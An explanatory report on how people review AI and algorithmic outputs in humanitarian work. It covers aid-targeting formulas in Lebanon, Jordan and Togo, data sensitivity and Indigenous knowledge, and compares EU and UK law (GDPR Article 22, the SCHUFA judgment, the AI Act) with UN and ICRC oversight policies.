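# Human review of AI outputs in humanitarian work, Indigenous knowledge and sensitive population data

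## What does human review of an AI output mean in these settings?

Human review of an AI output means a person examines what an AI system has produced and has the power to change or stop it. It matters to humanitarian organisations because their staff now use AI in much of their work, which includes handing out cash and food, registering refugees, running clinics and recording abuses in places hit by war or disaster.

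An *AI output* is anything an AI system produces that someone may act on, such as a score, ranking, match, summary, translation, message or map. Actions the system takes by itself also count. *Affected people* are those whose aid, safety, rights or reputation an output can change. Many of them never use the system, such as a mother who loses her food money because of a ranking.

### Five kinds of output

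In Lebanon, the World Food Programme (WFP) and the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) pay monthly cash to refugee families but don't have enough money for everyone in need. One way to choose recipients is a proxy means test, which appears in UNHCR's *Lebanon Response Plan (LRP) Overview and Scope* (2025). Analysts use regression on a recent household survey of income and spending to estimate how poverty relates to things that are easier to record, such as a household's assets. They then apply the result to every household on file, giving each a poverty score that can be used to rank them. For the June to August 2026 payments, the agencies used a "mathematical formula" alongside exposure to the recent conflict and protection risks (risks of violence and abuse), according to WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026).

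The agencies don't call their formula AI, and regression is an old statistical method. The case still belongs here because a family that drops down the list is affected in the same way whatever kind of model ranked it. Jordan has a similar programme, Takaful, which ranks families by income and well-being. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan* (2023) reported that errors, discriminatory policies and stereotypes about poverty were undermining the programme.

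A chatbot's answer often reaches the affected person with nobody in between. One aid worker who responded to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) had helped to develop chatbots for migrants, but had never found a use of AI that justified the cost and the ethical and security concerns. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes how a health-care chatbot, Babylon Health's symptom checker, went wrong in Britain. The country's health-care regulator raised cases in which the bot missed heart attacks, and one in which it suggested "hysteria" to a woman with a breast lump.

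AI's influence is less visible in report summaries. KoboToolbox, a survey platform used by tens of thousands of organisations, can already transcribe, translate and help analyse recorded interviews. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, its co-founders, Vinck and Pham, see this as useful but warn that a tool that groups and condenses testimony influences what the organisation ends up knowing. If forty people describe their flight and one mentions a militia checkpoint, the summary may leave it out, and an officer who reads only the summary won't know that it is missing.

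Another case is the data release, where an organisation publishes a map or a table. *How can I assess and manage the sensitivity of data*, from the Centre for Humanitarian Data at OCHA, the UN's office for coordinating relief, gives the example of clinic locations. Publishing them during a war can expose patients and staff to attack, while the same list would probably be harmless after a natural disaster. An AI tool that extracts the coordinates from old reports produces the same list and creates the same risk.

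The last kind is a text that draws on Indigenous knowledge. An agency might ask a language model for a leaflet on finding food and water in a drought, and give it notes from interviews with the elders of an Indigenous people. The leaflet could disclose a place or practice that the community does not share with outsiders, even if every sentence is accurate. *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 2026) warns that AI cannot reliably recognise culturally specific blind spots. The paper relies on human reviewers to catch them, but a reviewer from the capital or from Geneva may have the same blind spots. *Indigenous data sovereignty*, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their lands and their knowledge, points to the community itself as the reviewer, through its free, prior and informed consent (an uncoerced agreement, given beforehand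 and with full information, which it may withhold).

### Why a mistake costs more here

The *cost of error* is the harm done if someone acts on a wrong output. In an aid ranking, an *exclusion error* leaves out someone who qualifies for help, and an *inclusion error* gives help to someone who doesn't. Lebanon's summer payments for food and basic needs ran for three months, so a family wrongly left out in June had missed the entire cycle by September.

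People who depend on aid also can't easily refuse the system that allocates it. The *Glossary of Defined Terms and Abbreviations* in the International Committee of the Red Cross's data protection handbook defines consent as a freely given, specific and informed indication of a person's wishes. In Lebanon, families receiving cash assistance during the summer cycle had to complete a biometric card check within a week of being invited, or risk losing the next month's money. For the cycle that starts in November 2026, UNHCR's *Cash Assistance* describes a remote check that captures the recipient's photo and location, with self-service machines as the alternative. UNHCR uses these checks to confirm that the right family holds the card and is still in the country. A family that objects can skip the check, but taking part is hardly a free choice when refusing risks the money it needs for food.

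Some affected people are also hiding from an army or a militia. An agency can't take back their location once the wrong people have read it, whereas it can partly make up for a wrong score with a later payment.

People often have no *redress*, meaning a working way to challenge a decision and have it corrected. The Lebanese programme used to offer it, but WFP suspended it for April to September 2025. It was absent again in summer 2026, and UNHCR has announced that nobody will be able to appeal against selection in the cycle from November 2026 to June 2027 either. The agencies explain that they have spent the available money on as many families as possible from the start. This explanation has some merit, since a successful appeal needs funding, but it means that an exclusion error stands unless the agencies find it themselves. Courts are a poor substitute, because access to justice in emergencies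 may be limited or absent, as the Red Cross handbook's chapter on *Basic Principles of Data Protection* warns. Where people cannot appeal afterwards, reviewers need to catch more errors before the decision is made.

### Sensitive data without names

A dataset can still be sensitive after someone has deleted the names. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) is the forum in which UN bodies and other aid organisations agree on common policy. Its *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023) classifies data, whether personal or non-personal, as sensitive if unauthorised access or disclosure is likely to harm any person or group, or to damage an organisation's ability to work.

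The IASC uses the term "demographically identifiable information" for data that can identify a group by ethnicity, gender, age, occupation, religion or location. Such data can do harm even if it names nobody. For example, if a table of households by village and religion shows eleven households of a persecuted faith in one village, anyone looking for them would know where to go. *Introducing the Working Draft of the OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*, by the Centre for Humanitarian Data, makes the same point about survey results and geospatial data. The Centre's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* therefore apply to all of OCHA's operational data, including lists of which organisation is doing what and where.

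Sensitivity also changes with time and place, as the clinics show. Last year's answer may be out of date, so a reviewer has to ask who is looking for these people now and what those searchers could do with the columns that remain.

### Before, during and after

"A human checks it" can describe three quite different arrangements. In an imaginary aid programme something like Lebanon's, for example, a model ranks one family 60,400th, but there is only enough money for the first 60,000.

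*Review before use*, or having a *human in the loop*, means that a person must approve each output before anyone uses it. For example, no text message goes out until a caseworker has opened the family's file. If the record lists a working father but she knows from a visit that he died in March, she moves the family up the list. A *sign-off* is an approval recorded by a named person or body with the authority to refuse.

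With *monitoring during use*, also called *human on the loop*, the messages go out automatically while someone watches and can intervene. The supervisor never sees this family's case, but she may notice that selections in one district have halved since the last cycle, and she can stop the payments until a colleague finds the missing data file.

An *audit* checks decisions after they have taken effect. For example, a team visits a sample of rejected families in the autumn, finds that old records list many widows incorrectly, and corrects the records for the next round. By then, the wrongly rejected families have gone the whole summer without aid.

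The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It considers oversight of the running system potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. This "real-time" oversight would include both the caseworker with the open file and the supervisor with her district totals. The difference matters greatly to the family, because an output takes effect only if the caseworker approves it, whereas under the supervisor it takes effect unless someone stops it.

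### Approving a system and approving an output

*Deployment approval* is managers' decision to allow a system into use for a stated purpose, ideally after testing it. This happens before anyone reviews its outputs. *Output approval* is the decision to accept one result, such as a ranking or a translated message. An organisation shouldn't treat one as a substitute for the other, though it can easily do so.

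The cash programme for refugees in Lebanon shows why checking each file can't make up for a poor choice of system. Citing a 2022 evaluation of the programme, Development Pathways, a consultancy critical of this sort of targeting, reports that around 90 per cent of refugee households were classed as "severely vulnerable" and that the proxy means test score did not distinguish well between them. If so, a caseworker reviewing the list would see one very poor family after another, each plausibly placed wherever the formula had put it. Even a careful review could miss the fault, which only the people who decide whether to use the score can address.

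Conversely, a sound model can still be wrong about a particular family. A proxy means test uses data collected at one point in time, so its formula will give the wrong answer about a father who died afterwards. If tests showed that a model was right about 98% of families, it would still make about 1,200 mistakes across 60,000 families, and the tests wouldn't identify which families those were.

*Prior approval* sits between the two. A person or body approves a rule or trigger in advance, for instance that a flood forecast above a certain level releases cash to certain villages, so no one has to approve each payment. It is narrower than general permission to run a forecasting system because it specifies which actions may follow from which outputs.

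These approvals mean little if the person giving them can't refuse. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students ended up with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so it could advise but not sign off.

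The Academy's guide, which it published in May 2026 with the non-profit Data Friendly Space, uses "human in the loop" more loosely, for any approach in which people guide, validate, improve or override AI's output before acting on it. Much of its advice is sensible and concrete:

- Decide before deployment exactly where review must happen.
- Choose reviewers with the knowledge and authority to act, since a protection specialist and a data analyst will catch different things.
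- Make it easy to override the system, and record every override.
- Name one person who answers for each decision.
- Give affected people a channel to contest decisions about them.

The guide also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead people to reject it. The Academy says staff should check a finding more closely when it concerns displaced people or survivors of violence, when the situation is changing quickly, when the result is surprising or suspiciously neat, and when a major decision depends on it.

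Its sample checklist, though, doesn't separate the two approvals. The officer using a summary can say whether someone has verified it against trusted sources, but she probably can't say who trained the model or on what data. Those questions are for whoever bought the model. The Academy also claims that acting on a flawed finding always does more harm than the time lost to checking. That can't be right as a general rule, because most of the findings checked turn out to be fine, and in an emergency the delay itself does harm. EDPS (2026) offers a more defensible principle in a checklist on human intervention, which is that oversight should be proportionate to risk. Organisations put this into practice with *risk tiers*, classes of AI uses that require the same safeguards.

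### How far practice has run ahead of the rules

The best-known figures on AI use in the sector come from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and Data Friendly Space, which builds data and AI tools for them. The first ran in May and June 2025. The second, a pulse survey, followed in January 2026, and its results appear in the Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026).

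| Share of respondents who reported | 2025 (2,539 people, 144 countries and territories) | January 2026 (1,729 responses, over 120 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| having used AI tools for work | 93% | 95.3% |
| using them daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| a formal AI policy in their organisation | 22% | 23.3% |
| AI widely integrated in their organisation | 8% | 9% |
| better decisions thanks to AI | 38% | 54% |
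| using AI agents | no figure | 29.8% |

In 2025 the partners shared the survey through their own networks, social media and newsletters, and anyone who felt connected to the humanitarian sector could answer. Many respondents probably came from Kaya, the Academy's online learning platform. For the follow-up, the partners posted another open invitation, *Tracking trends in humanitarian AI adoption*, with a closing date of January 31. They admit that their 2025 sample was probably more digitally skilled and more positive about technology than the wider workforce, and that an online survey misses people with poor internet access. Data Friendly Space also owns an AI platform, as the 2025 report discloses.

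So the 93 per cent is very likely too high for aid workers as a whole, though nobody can say by how much. The policy figure could be too high or too low. It counts respondents, not organisations, so ten colleagues from one agency count ten times, and a junior employee may not know that a policy exists. The Academy's guide wrongly reports the result as "fewer than one quarter of organisations".

The change between the surveys is even weaker evidence. The policy figure rose by one and a half points, but chance alone could move it by about two and a half points either way, even with two perfectly random samples of this size. The share who credit AI with better decisions rose by too much for chance to explain, but a different mix of volunteers might account for some of the rise. That share also reflects how people feel about their decisions, so it doesn't show that the decisions improved.

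Even so, the bias would have to be enormous to account for most of the gap between 95 and 23 per cent. The gap looks widest in the organisations with the least money. In the 2026 survey, local organisations had the highest daily use, but only 13 per cent of their respondents reported a policy, against 31 per cent in international NGOs and 39 per cent in UN agencies. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Parkinson, 2026) describes a training course in November 2025 for 28 Sudanese responders from volunteer groups and local NGOs, who were already using AI without guidance. One said they had relied on it since the start of the war to meet donors' requirements.

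Most of this use is writing, research and translation with commercial tools such as ChatGPT. Fewer than one respondent in ten used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. The surveys therefore provide much more information about summaries and reports than about aid rankings, which a handful of specialists may run for a whole country. The figure for agents deserves more attention because the briefing defines them as technology that takes actions on behalf of users, and an agent may complete an action before anyone reviews it. However, Parkinson, who co-led the research, calls them "custom-built" agents, so respondents may have had different kinds of tools in mind.

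Some aid workers take care with sensitive data even without a policy. An aid worker in Yemen told the 2025 researchers about using AI to create a spreadsheet template for removing duplicate names from an aid list, while keeping the list itself out of the AI tool. Another, in Lebanon, had paid out of pocket for a separate AI agent for sensitive data. These safeguards are reasonable, but they depend on individual judgement and, in the Lebanese case, on the worker's own money. Liz Devine of the aid organisation GOAL, speaking at a webinar that Parkinson reports, asked for minimum standards that organisations agree on, at least for protection work and gender-based violence. She thought organisations were slow to adopt AI officially partly because they lacked such standards and did not want to put out tools that they couldn't back up with ethical safeguards.

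## What do laws and humanitarian organisations' own policies require?

The law already sets some minimum standards. The European Union has had a rule on automated decisions about people since 2018, and its AI Act will add duties of human oversight for certain uses from December 2027. Legislators did not write either with aid work in mind, and courts cannot easily enforce them against the UN agencies that run many of the largest programmes. Those agencies have their own policies, which are much looser.

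### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes "profiling", the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, economic situation or movements. The right applies whether the processing uses a regression formula or a neural network.

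An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The conditions are stricter for data on religion, ethnicity or health, and for biometric data used to identify someone.

An aid organisation would struggle to meet any of these conditions. People who receive aid rarely have a contract for it, and few laws authorise a charity to select families by machine. Consent is also doubtful when a family that refuses could lose its food money.

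The word "solely" therefore matters, since an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, token involvement is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who opens a family's file and can move the family up the list would probably meet that standard, but a manager who approves 60,000 rows at once would not.

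### The SCHUFA judgment

Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another makes the formal decision, as in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

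The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. It relied on the German court's finding about the effect on the person, which was that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22, even though a bank formally makes the final decision.

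The court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, because it would not count as having made a decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. This matters in aid work, where a family may not know it has a score.

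The judgment doesn't set a percentage above which a score becomes "determining". The Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023). Other courts will have to look at the facts of each case.

Suppose that an outside company supplies the ranking in the imaginary aid programme, and caseworkers change the result for 300 of the 60,000 families. They have followed the ranking 99.5% of the time, which looks a lot like a determining role. But that figure alone doesn't prove the ranking had such a role, because an excellent ranking would also need few changes. The organisation would have a stronger case if it showed that caseworkers looked at evidence the score had left out, and had the time and authority to depart from the score. If the organisation calculates the score itself, the gap that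 worried the Court doesn't arise in the same way, and the question is again whether its own staff's involvement is real.

Article 22 also covers only some of the outputs that aid organisations need to review. It usually covers a ranking of families, but not a chatbot's general advice or a summary of forty interviews, because these don't decide anything about a particular person. If a map of clinics contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply and the organisation must look to separate data-sharing rules. Article 22 also doesn't help a community that objects to a leaflet using its knowledge, because the right belongs to individuals. The community would have to look for collective rights in Indigenous rights instruments.

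### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Parliament didn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify.

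Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. British organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion, remain tightly restricted. Many aid rankings would use such data, because illness and disability are common signs of need.

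British courts need not follow EU judgments given after 2020, including SCHUFA, but they may take them into account. The duty to consider profiling nevertheless supports a similar conclusion, because the more the outcome depends on a score, the harder it is to say that the person at the end of the process is meaningfully involved.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to:

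- understand what the system can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must then give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

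None of this obliges anyone to approve each output. A supervisor who watches district totals and can stop the payments might satisfy Article 14 without opening any family's file. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Some uses may therefore need a person to approve each output, but the Act generally leaves that choice to the provider and the user.

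The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule doesn't cover checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so the card check in Lebanon would fall outside it even if Lebanon were in the EU.

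EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which directly affects refugees. A false match at a border can link an asylum seeker to someone else's criminal record or earlier application, and the person may have little chance to prove the mistake. The harm from such errors seems to favour keeping the second reviewer, despite the need for quick decisions at a border.

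Under Article 50 of the Act, an organisation that uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it did so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives organisations a reason to have someone review the text, but the article doesn't require them to check that it is right. A German charity that publishes AI-written flood advice, for example, can publish it without review if it discloses that AI wrote it.

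### Which uses are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses by purpose. Three of its entries come close to humanitarian work:

- **Public benefits.** Systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- **Emergencies.** Systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help, or triage patients in emergency health care.
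- **Migration, asylum and borders.** Systems that help public authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including the reliability of evidence. The entry also covers certain assessments of the risk a person poses and tools that identify people, but not the verification of travel documents.

The first entry is awkward for charities because it depends on whether they are acting on behalf of a public authority. A charity is doing so when a Dutch municipality asks it to run the municipality's emergency benefits, but probably not when it uses the same software to distribute its own donors' money, even though the families receiving help would notice no difference.

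Under Article 6(3), a provider can also argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies, which rules out a public authority's tool that scores applicants on their income and circumstances.

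A tool that summarises asylum interviews might be exempt from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Its provider could call the summary preparatory work, even though omitting a mention of one militia checkpoint might change the caseworker's view of the claim. The provider assesses for itself whether the exemption applies, documents that assessment and registers the system in an EU database.

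The 2026 amendments, set out in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still require registration, but providers no longer have to include a summary of why they consider the system exempt. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but a refugee organisation searching the database will find less information than it would have under the original Act.

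### The new dates

The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It does not change the Annex III list, but it delays the duties attached to it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

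In October 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone running a benefits or asylum system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does. Many older systems will remain exempt even after the new date. If a system was on the market or in use before its duties begin, they apply only once someone significantly changes its design. The exemption also covers later copies of the system. A private clinic could acquire a triage tool in 2029 and use it without the new safeguards if the first copy had lawfully gone on sale in November 2027 and the design hadn't changed since. For older systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

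The Omnibus also relaxes a duty that affects reviewers. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, which is easier to meet with an online course. This general duty is separate from the requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems.

Another change could improve audits by letting organisations now process sensitive categories of data to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems. The law allows this only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. An auditor may need to know who belongs to a religious minority to check whether a ranking pushes its members down the list, but a persecutor could also use that dataset.

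### Where these laws stop

EU law can apply to an organisation's work outside the EU. The GDPR covers data processing by an EU-based charity even when the families are in Sudan, so Article 22 still applies if a Berlin charity runs its ranking in Khartoum. The AI Act covers organisations established in the EU that use AI.

The UN, however, has immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity, under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. UNHCR and WFP share this protection. The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, but it has comparable immunities under agreements with Switzerland and other countries where it works. A French regulator therefore can't order any of the three to show how it scored a family, and a court generally can't hear that family's complaint.

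Immunity also protects the people in the files. The 1946 Convention makes UN archives inviolable, so a government that wants a list of the dissidents among its refugees can't lawfully seize it from UNHCR. Removing the immunity to give a friendly regulator access could give a hostile one access too. But immunity also leaves the organisations that hold some of the most sensitive data in the world largely supervising themselves.

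Their suppliers don't automatically share this immunity, and the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA might bring some of them under Article 22. For example, if a French company calculates a score for its own purposes and a UN agency follows it almost every time, the company could itself be making the automated decision. The argument is much weaker if the company only processes data on the agency's instructions, because Article 22 is aimed at the organisation that controls the processing. Most aid contracts probably work this way.

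The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Briefing Note on Artificial Intelligence and the Humanitarian Sector* (2024) describes global AI regulation as fragmented, with approaches ranging from outright bans to adapting existing laws. Many crises happen in countries with no AI law, but other laws may still apply. Kenya, which hosts several hundred thousand refugees, has a rule very like Article 22 of the GDPR in its Data Protection Act of 2019. A charity working in the Kakuma refugee camp is subject to that rule, but a UN agency there can claim immunity.

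European rules don't protect a family that the formula leaves out of Lebanon's refugee cash programme, both because Lebanon is outside the EU and because the two agencies choosing the recipients are UN bodies. The family has to rely on what the agencies have promised.

### What the organisations promise

The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024, and Pierrick Devidal, one of its senior policy advisers, has explained its reasoning. UNHCR (2025) published its *UNHCR AI Approach* the following August. The *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System*, which the heads of UN organisations endorsed in 2022, also apply to both agencies in the Lebanese programme. OCHA's briefing note is the weakest of the four documents because it is advice rather than policy.

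| Document | Who should review what | Wording | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC AI policy, as Devidal describes it | Qualified professionals regularly review AI tools throughout their life | He writes that the approach "demands" this, but calls the policy "aspirational" | The ICRC's Digital Governance Board |
| UNHCR's AI Approach | People stay "in command" at all stages and oversee AI processes; it names no reviewer for single outputs | Mostly "will" | Internal boards and risk registers |
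| UN-system principles | Organisations guarantee human oversight and the ability to override a system | Mostly "should", but they "must not" hand over life-and-death decisions or others affecting fundamental rights | Each organisation itself |
| OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's briefing note | A "human in the loop" assesses quality and accuracy | Neither "must" nor "should", only a warning that problems "may" follow without one | Nobody |

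Only the UN-system principles distinguish between types of decision. They protect the Lebanese family only if its monthly cash is a matter of fundamental rights. It arguably is, since people have a right to adequate food. But an agency could reply that no family has a right to a place in a programme that can't afford to help everyone. It could also argue that humans still make the decision because managers approve the formula, and no outside judge can rule against it on either point.

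The ICRC's approach is stricter about whether to use AI at all. Devidal writes that the organisation should not use AI without effective safeguards, and should avoid AI that makes it less able to meet people directly. He treats administrative uses as potentially low-risk, and tools that affect aid or contact with people as much more serious. People who can't or don't want to rely on AI should have an accessible alternative, and there should be working procedures for complaints and remedies. However, the professionals he describes review tools rather than individual outputs.

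UNHCR's term "human-in-command" has a similar limit. It normally means that people control the system as a whole, including whether and when to use it, which is closer to approving a deployment than approving each output. UNHCR has several internal bodies for this, including a Transformation Governance Board that guides its digital projects and an Architecture Review Board that checks whether AI tools are secure and fit its other systems. Managers must also complete a risk review, where they can record AI-related risks. None of these bodies is meant to check individual outputs before they reach refugees.

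In countries where UNHCR itself decides who counts as a refugee, it conducts about 25,000 interviews a year, lasting three hours on average. It is developing a tool to find out where cases get stuck, and promises that the tool is not aimed at automating eligibility decisions. UNHCR also wants to transcribe the interviews automatically, and calls accurate records a key safeguard for fair decisions. But it doesn't say who would check a transcript in a minority language such as Sorani Kurdish before a caseworker relied on it.

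UNHCR is equally vague about the models that look for irregularities in its registration, aid and resettlement data. It registers an average of 100,000 refugees a month and hopes to detect people who misrepresent their situation. A model that wrongly flagged one registration in a thousand would put 100 people a month under suspicion. UNHCR writes that its separate tool for cash programmes flags irregularities "for review", but it doesn't say this about the registration data. An officer may well examine every flag in practice, but the published approach doesn't require it, so a refugee whose aid stopped without that review could not cite a rule that had been broken.

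OCHA's note warns against depending on AI without a human in the loop, but it also describes a typhoon model in the Philippines whose forecasts trigger aid once they pass an agreed threshold. The two are consistent if people approved the threshold in advance, but the note gives staff no rule for deciding when prior approval is enough. OCHA's firmer commitments are about data. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's guidelines cover the information entered into an AI tool better than they cover its output.

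Devidal argues that humanitarians don't need to invent new norms, because human rights, humanitarian and data protection law already apply to AI. He is right that the principles exist, but *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* makes the stronger point about enforcement. It argues that ethical guidance and retrospective oversight give people little protection when the institutions involved are unequal, so organisations need enforceable legal obligations. The "must not" in the UN principles would protect refugees much better if a body outside the agency could enforce it.

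Such a body could be an independent panel rather than a national court. UN organisations could give the panel access to their files and agree in advance to follow its rulings, which would avoid handing the archives to governments. Donors could also make review a condition of funding. The British government has already funded one possible standard, CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* (2026), a governance framework for proportionate use of AI in aid work, but it is guidance and is binding only where a contract requires it.

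## May an AI system decide who receives aid or protection?

When a system ranks families for aid, its output matters most at the cutoff, where the money runs out. Staff are deciding with the system's help if they read files on both sides of the cutoff, but if they read only the files above it, the system has in effect rejected every family below.

### From data to a list of names

Automated targeting means choosing recipients with data and a formula. It usually has four steps, and errors can enter at each one:

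1. The organisation gathers records about the people it might help, from registration forms, surveys, government files or phone use. A family without a record gets no score, however poor it is.
2. A model turns each record into a score, as a proxy means test does. It will misjudge families whose hardship doesn't show in the records, such as one that spends half its income on a child's medicine.
3. Managers set a cutoff, usually by dividing the budget by the size of a payment. Families just above and just below it may be equally poor.
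4. The programme notifies and pays the families above the cutoff. A wrong phone number or an expired card can still cost a family its money.

When places are scarce, inclusion errors lead to exclusion errors. If a programme has exactly as many places as there are qualifying families, each place given to a family that doesn't qualify leaves a qualifying family without one.

Some programmes also filter people before ranking them. Jordan's Takaful first removes families that fail basic eligibility rules, according to Human Rights Watch. One wrong entry can therefore rule a family out before the model scores it. *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) reports that officials defended the system as accurate because it draws on data from over thirty government agencies. They may be right on average, but each added database is another place where the state can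 confuse two people or keep an outdated entry.

### What happened in Togo

In April 2020 Togo's government launched Novissi, which sent emergency cash to people whose work had stopped in the COVID-19 lockdowns. The government had no register of household incomes, so it began with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, whom it found through the voter roll. When it expanded the programme to the rural poor, it had money for about 60,000 people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the selection method they developed for this expansion. They were evaluating their own system, but they report its failures in detail.

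Researchers identified the poorest cantons using a model that estimated wealth from satellite images for every 2.4-kilometre square in the country. In September 2020 surveyors phoned people in those areas and completed 8,915 interviews about possessions and living conditions. The researchers used the answers to calculate a poverty score for each person, matched the scores to the same people's phone records, and trained a second model to predict the score from patterns of phone use. They could then estimate the poverty of subscribers whom nobody had interviewed. People registered by dialling in from a basic phone and received the money through it, so the programme could accept or refuse them without an official meeting them.

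The rural budget could cover 29 per cent of the people in these areas, so the researchers measured how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would miss.

| Method | Rural programme, 2020 | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
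| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Novissi's original rule (informal workers) | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test with a full registry | no data | 37% |

Targeting aid with phone data was more accurate than the geographic methods that Togo's government was considering, but it still missed 53 per cent of the people the government most wanted to reach. The simulation had as many places as there were people in the target group, so 53 per cent of the places also went to people outside it. These inclusion errors probably did less harm than the exclusions, since more than half of Togo's population lives below the international poverty line and many of those wrongly included would still have been poor.

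The researchers report that their method reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with geographic targeting. The lower end of that range comes from the national simulation. In the rural programme, the reduction was 13 to 21 per cent, or 8 to 14 percentage points. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly attributes the whole range to the rural programme.

The phone model's exclusion errors were 9 to 35 per cent higher than those of methods that need a full registry, which Togo did not have and had no time to build during the pandemic. The 37 per cent in the table is also too favourable, because the researchers simulated a perfectly calibrated formula, and real formulas become less accurate as they age.

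Two features of the tests limit what we can conclude from these figures. The rural test defined "poor" using another formula, which accounted for only about 48 per cent of the variation in people's spending. Both tests also left out people and households without a phone number in use, including some of the families most likely to need help. In the countryside, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. The model did not systematically misjudge women, but women who couldn't register were still excluded. Several people could register through one phone using separate SIM cards, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

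Even people with phones had trouble registering for the rural programme. Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried, 72 per cent succeeded, after an average of four attempts. About 27 per cent of registrations didn't match any phone records, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or used one they rarely called from. The model had no phone records to score these people on, so a reviewer who checked only its scores would never have seen them.

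The model also became outdated quickly. In tests where either the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, precision (the share of selected people who were really poor) fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly cancelling the gain over geographic targeting. A programme that reuses last year's model may therefore be accepting the privacy risks of phone data for very little benefit.

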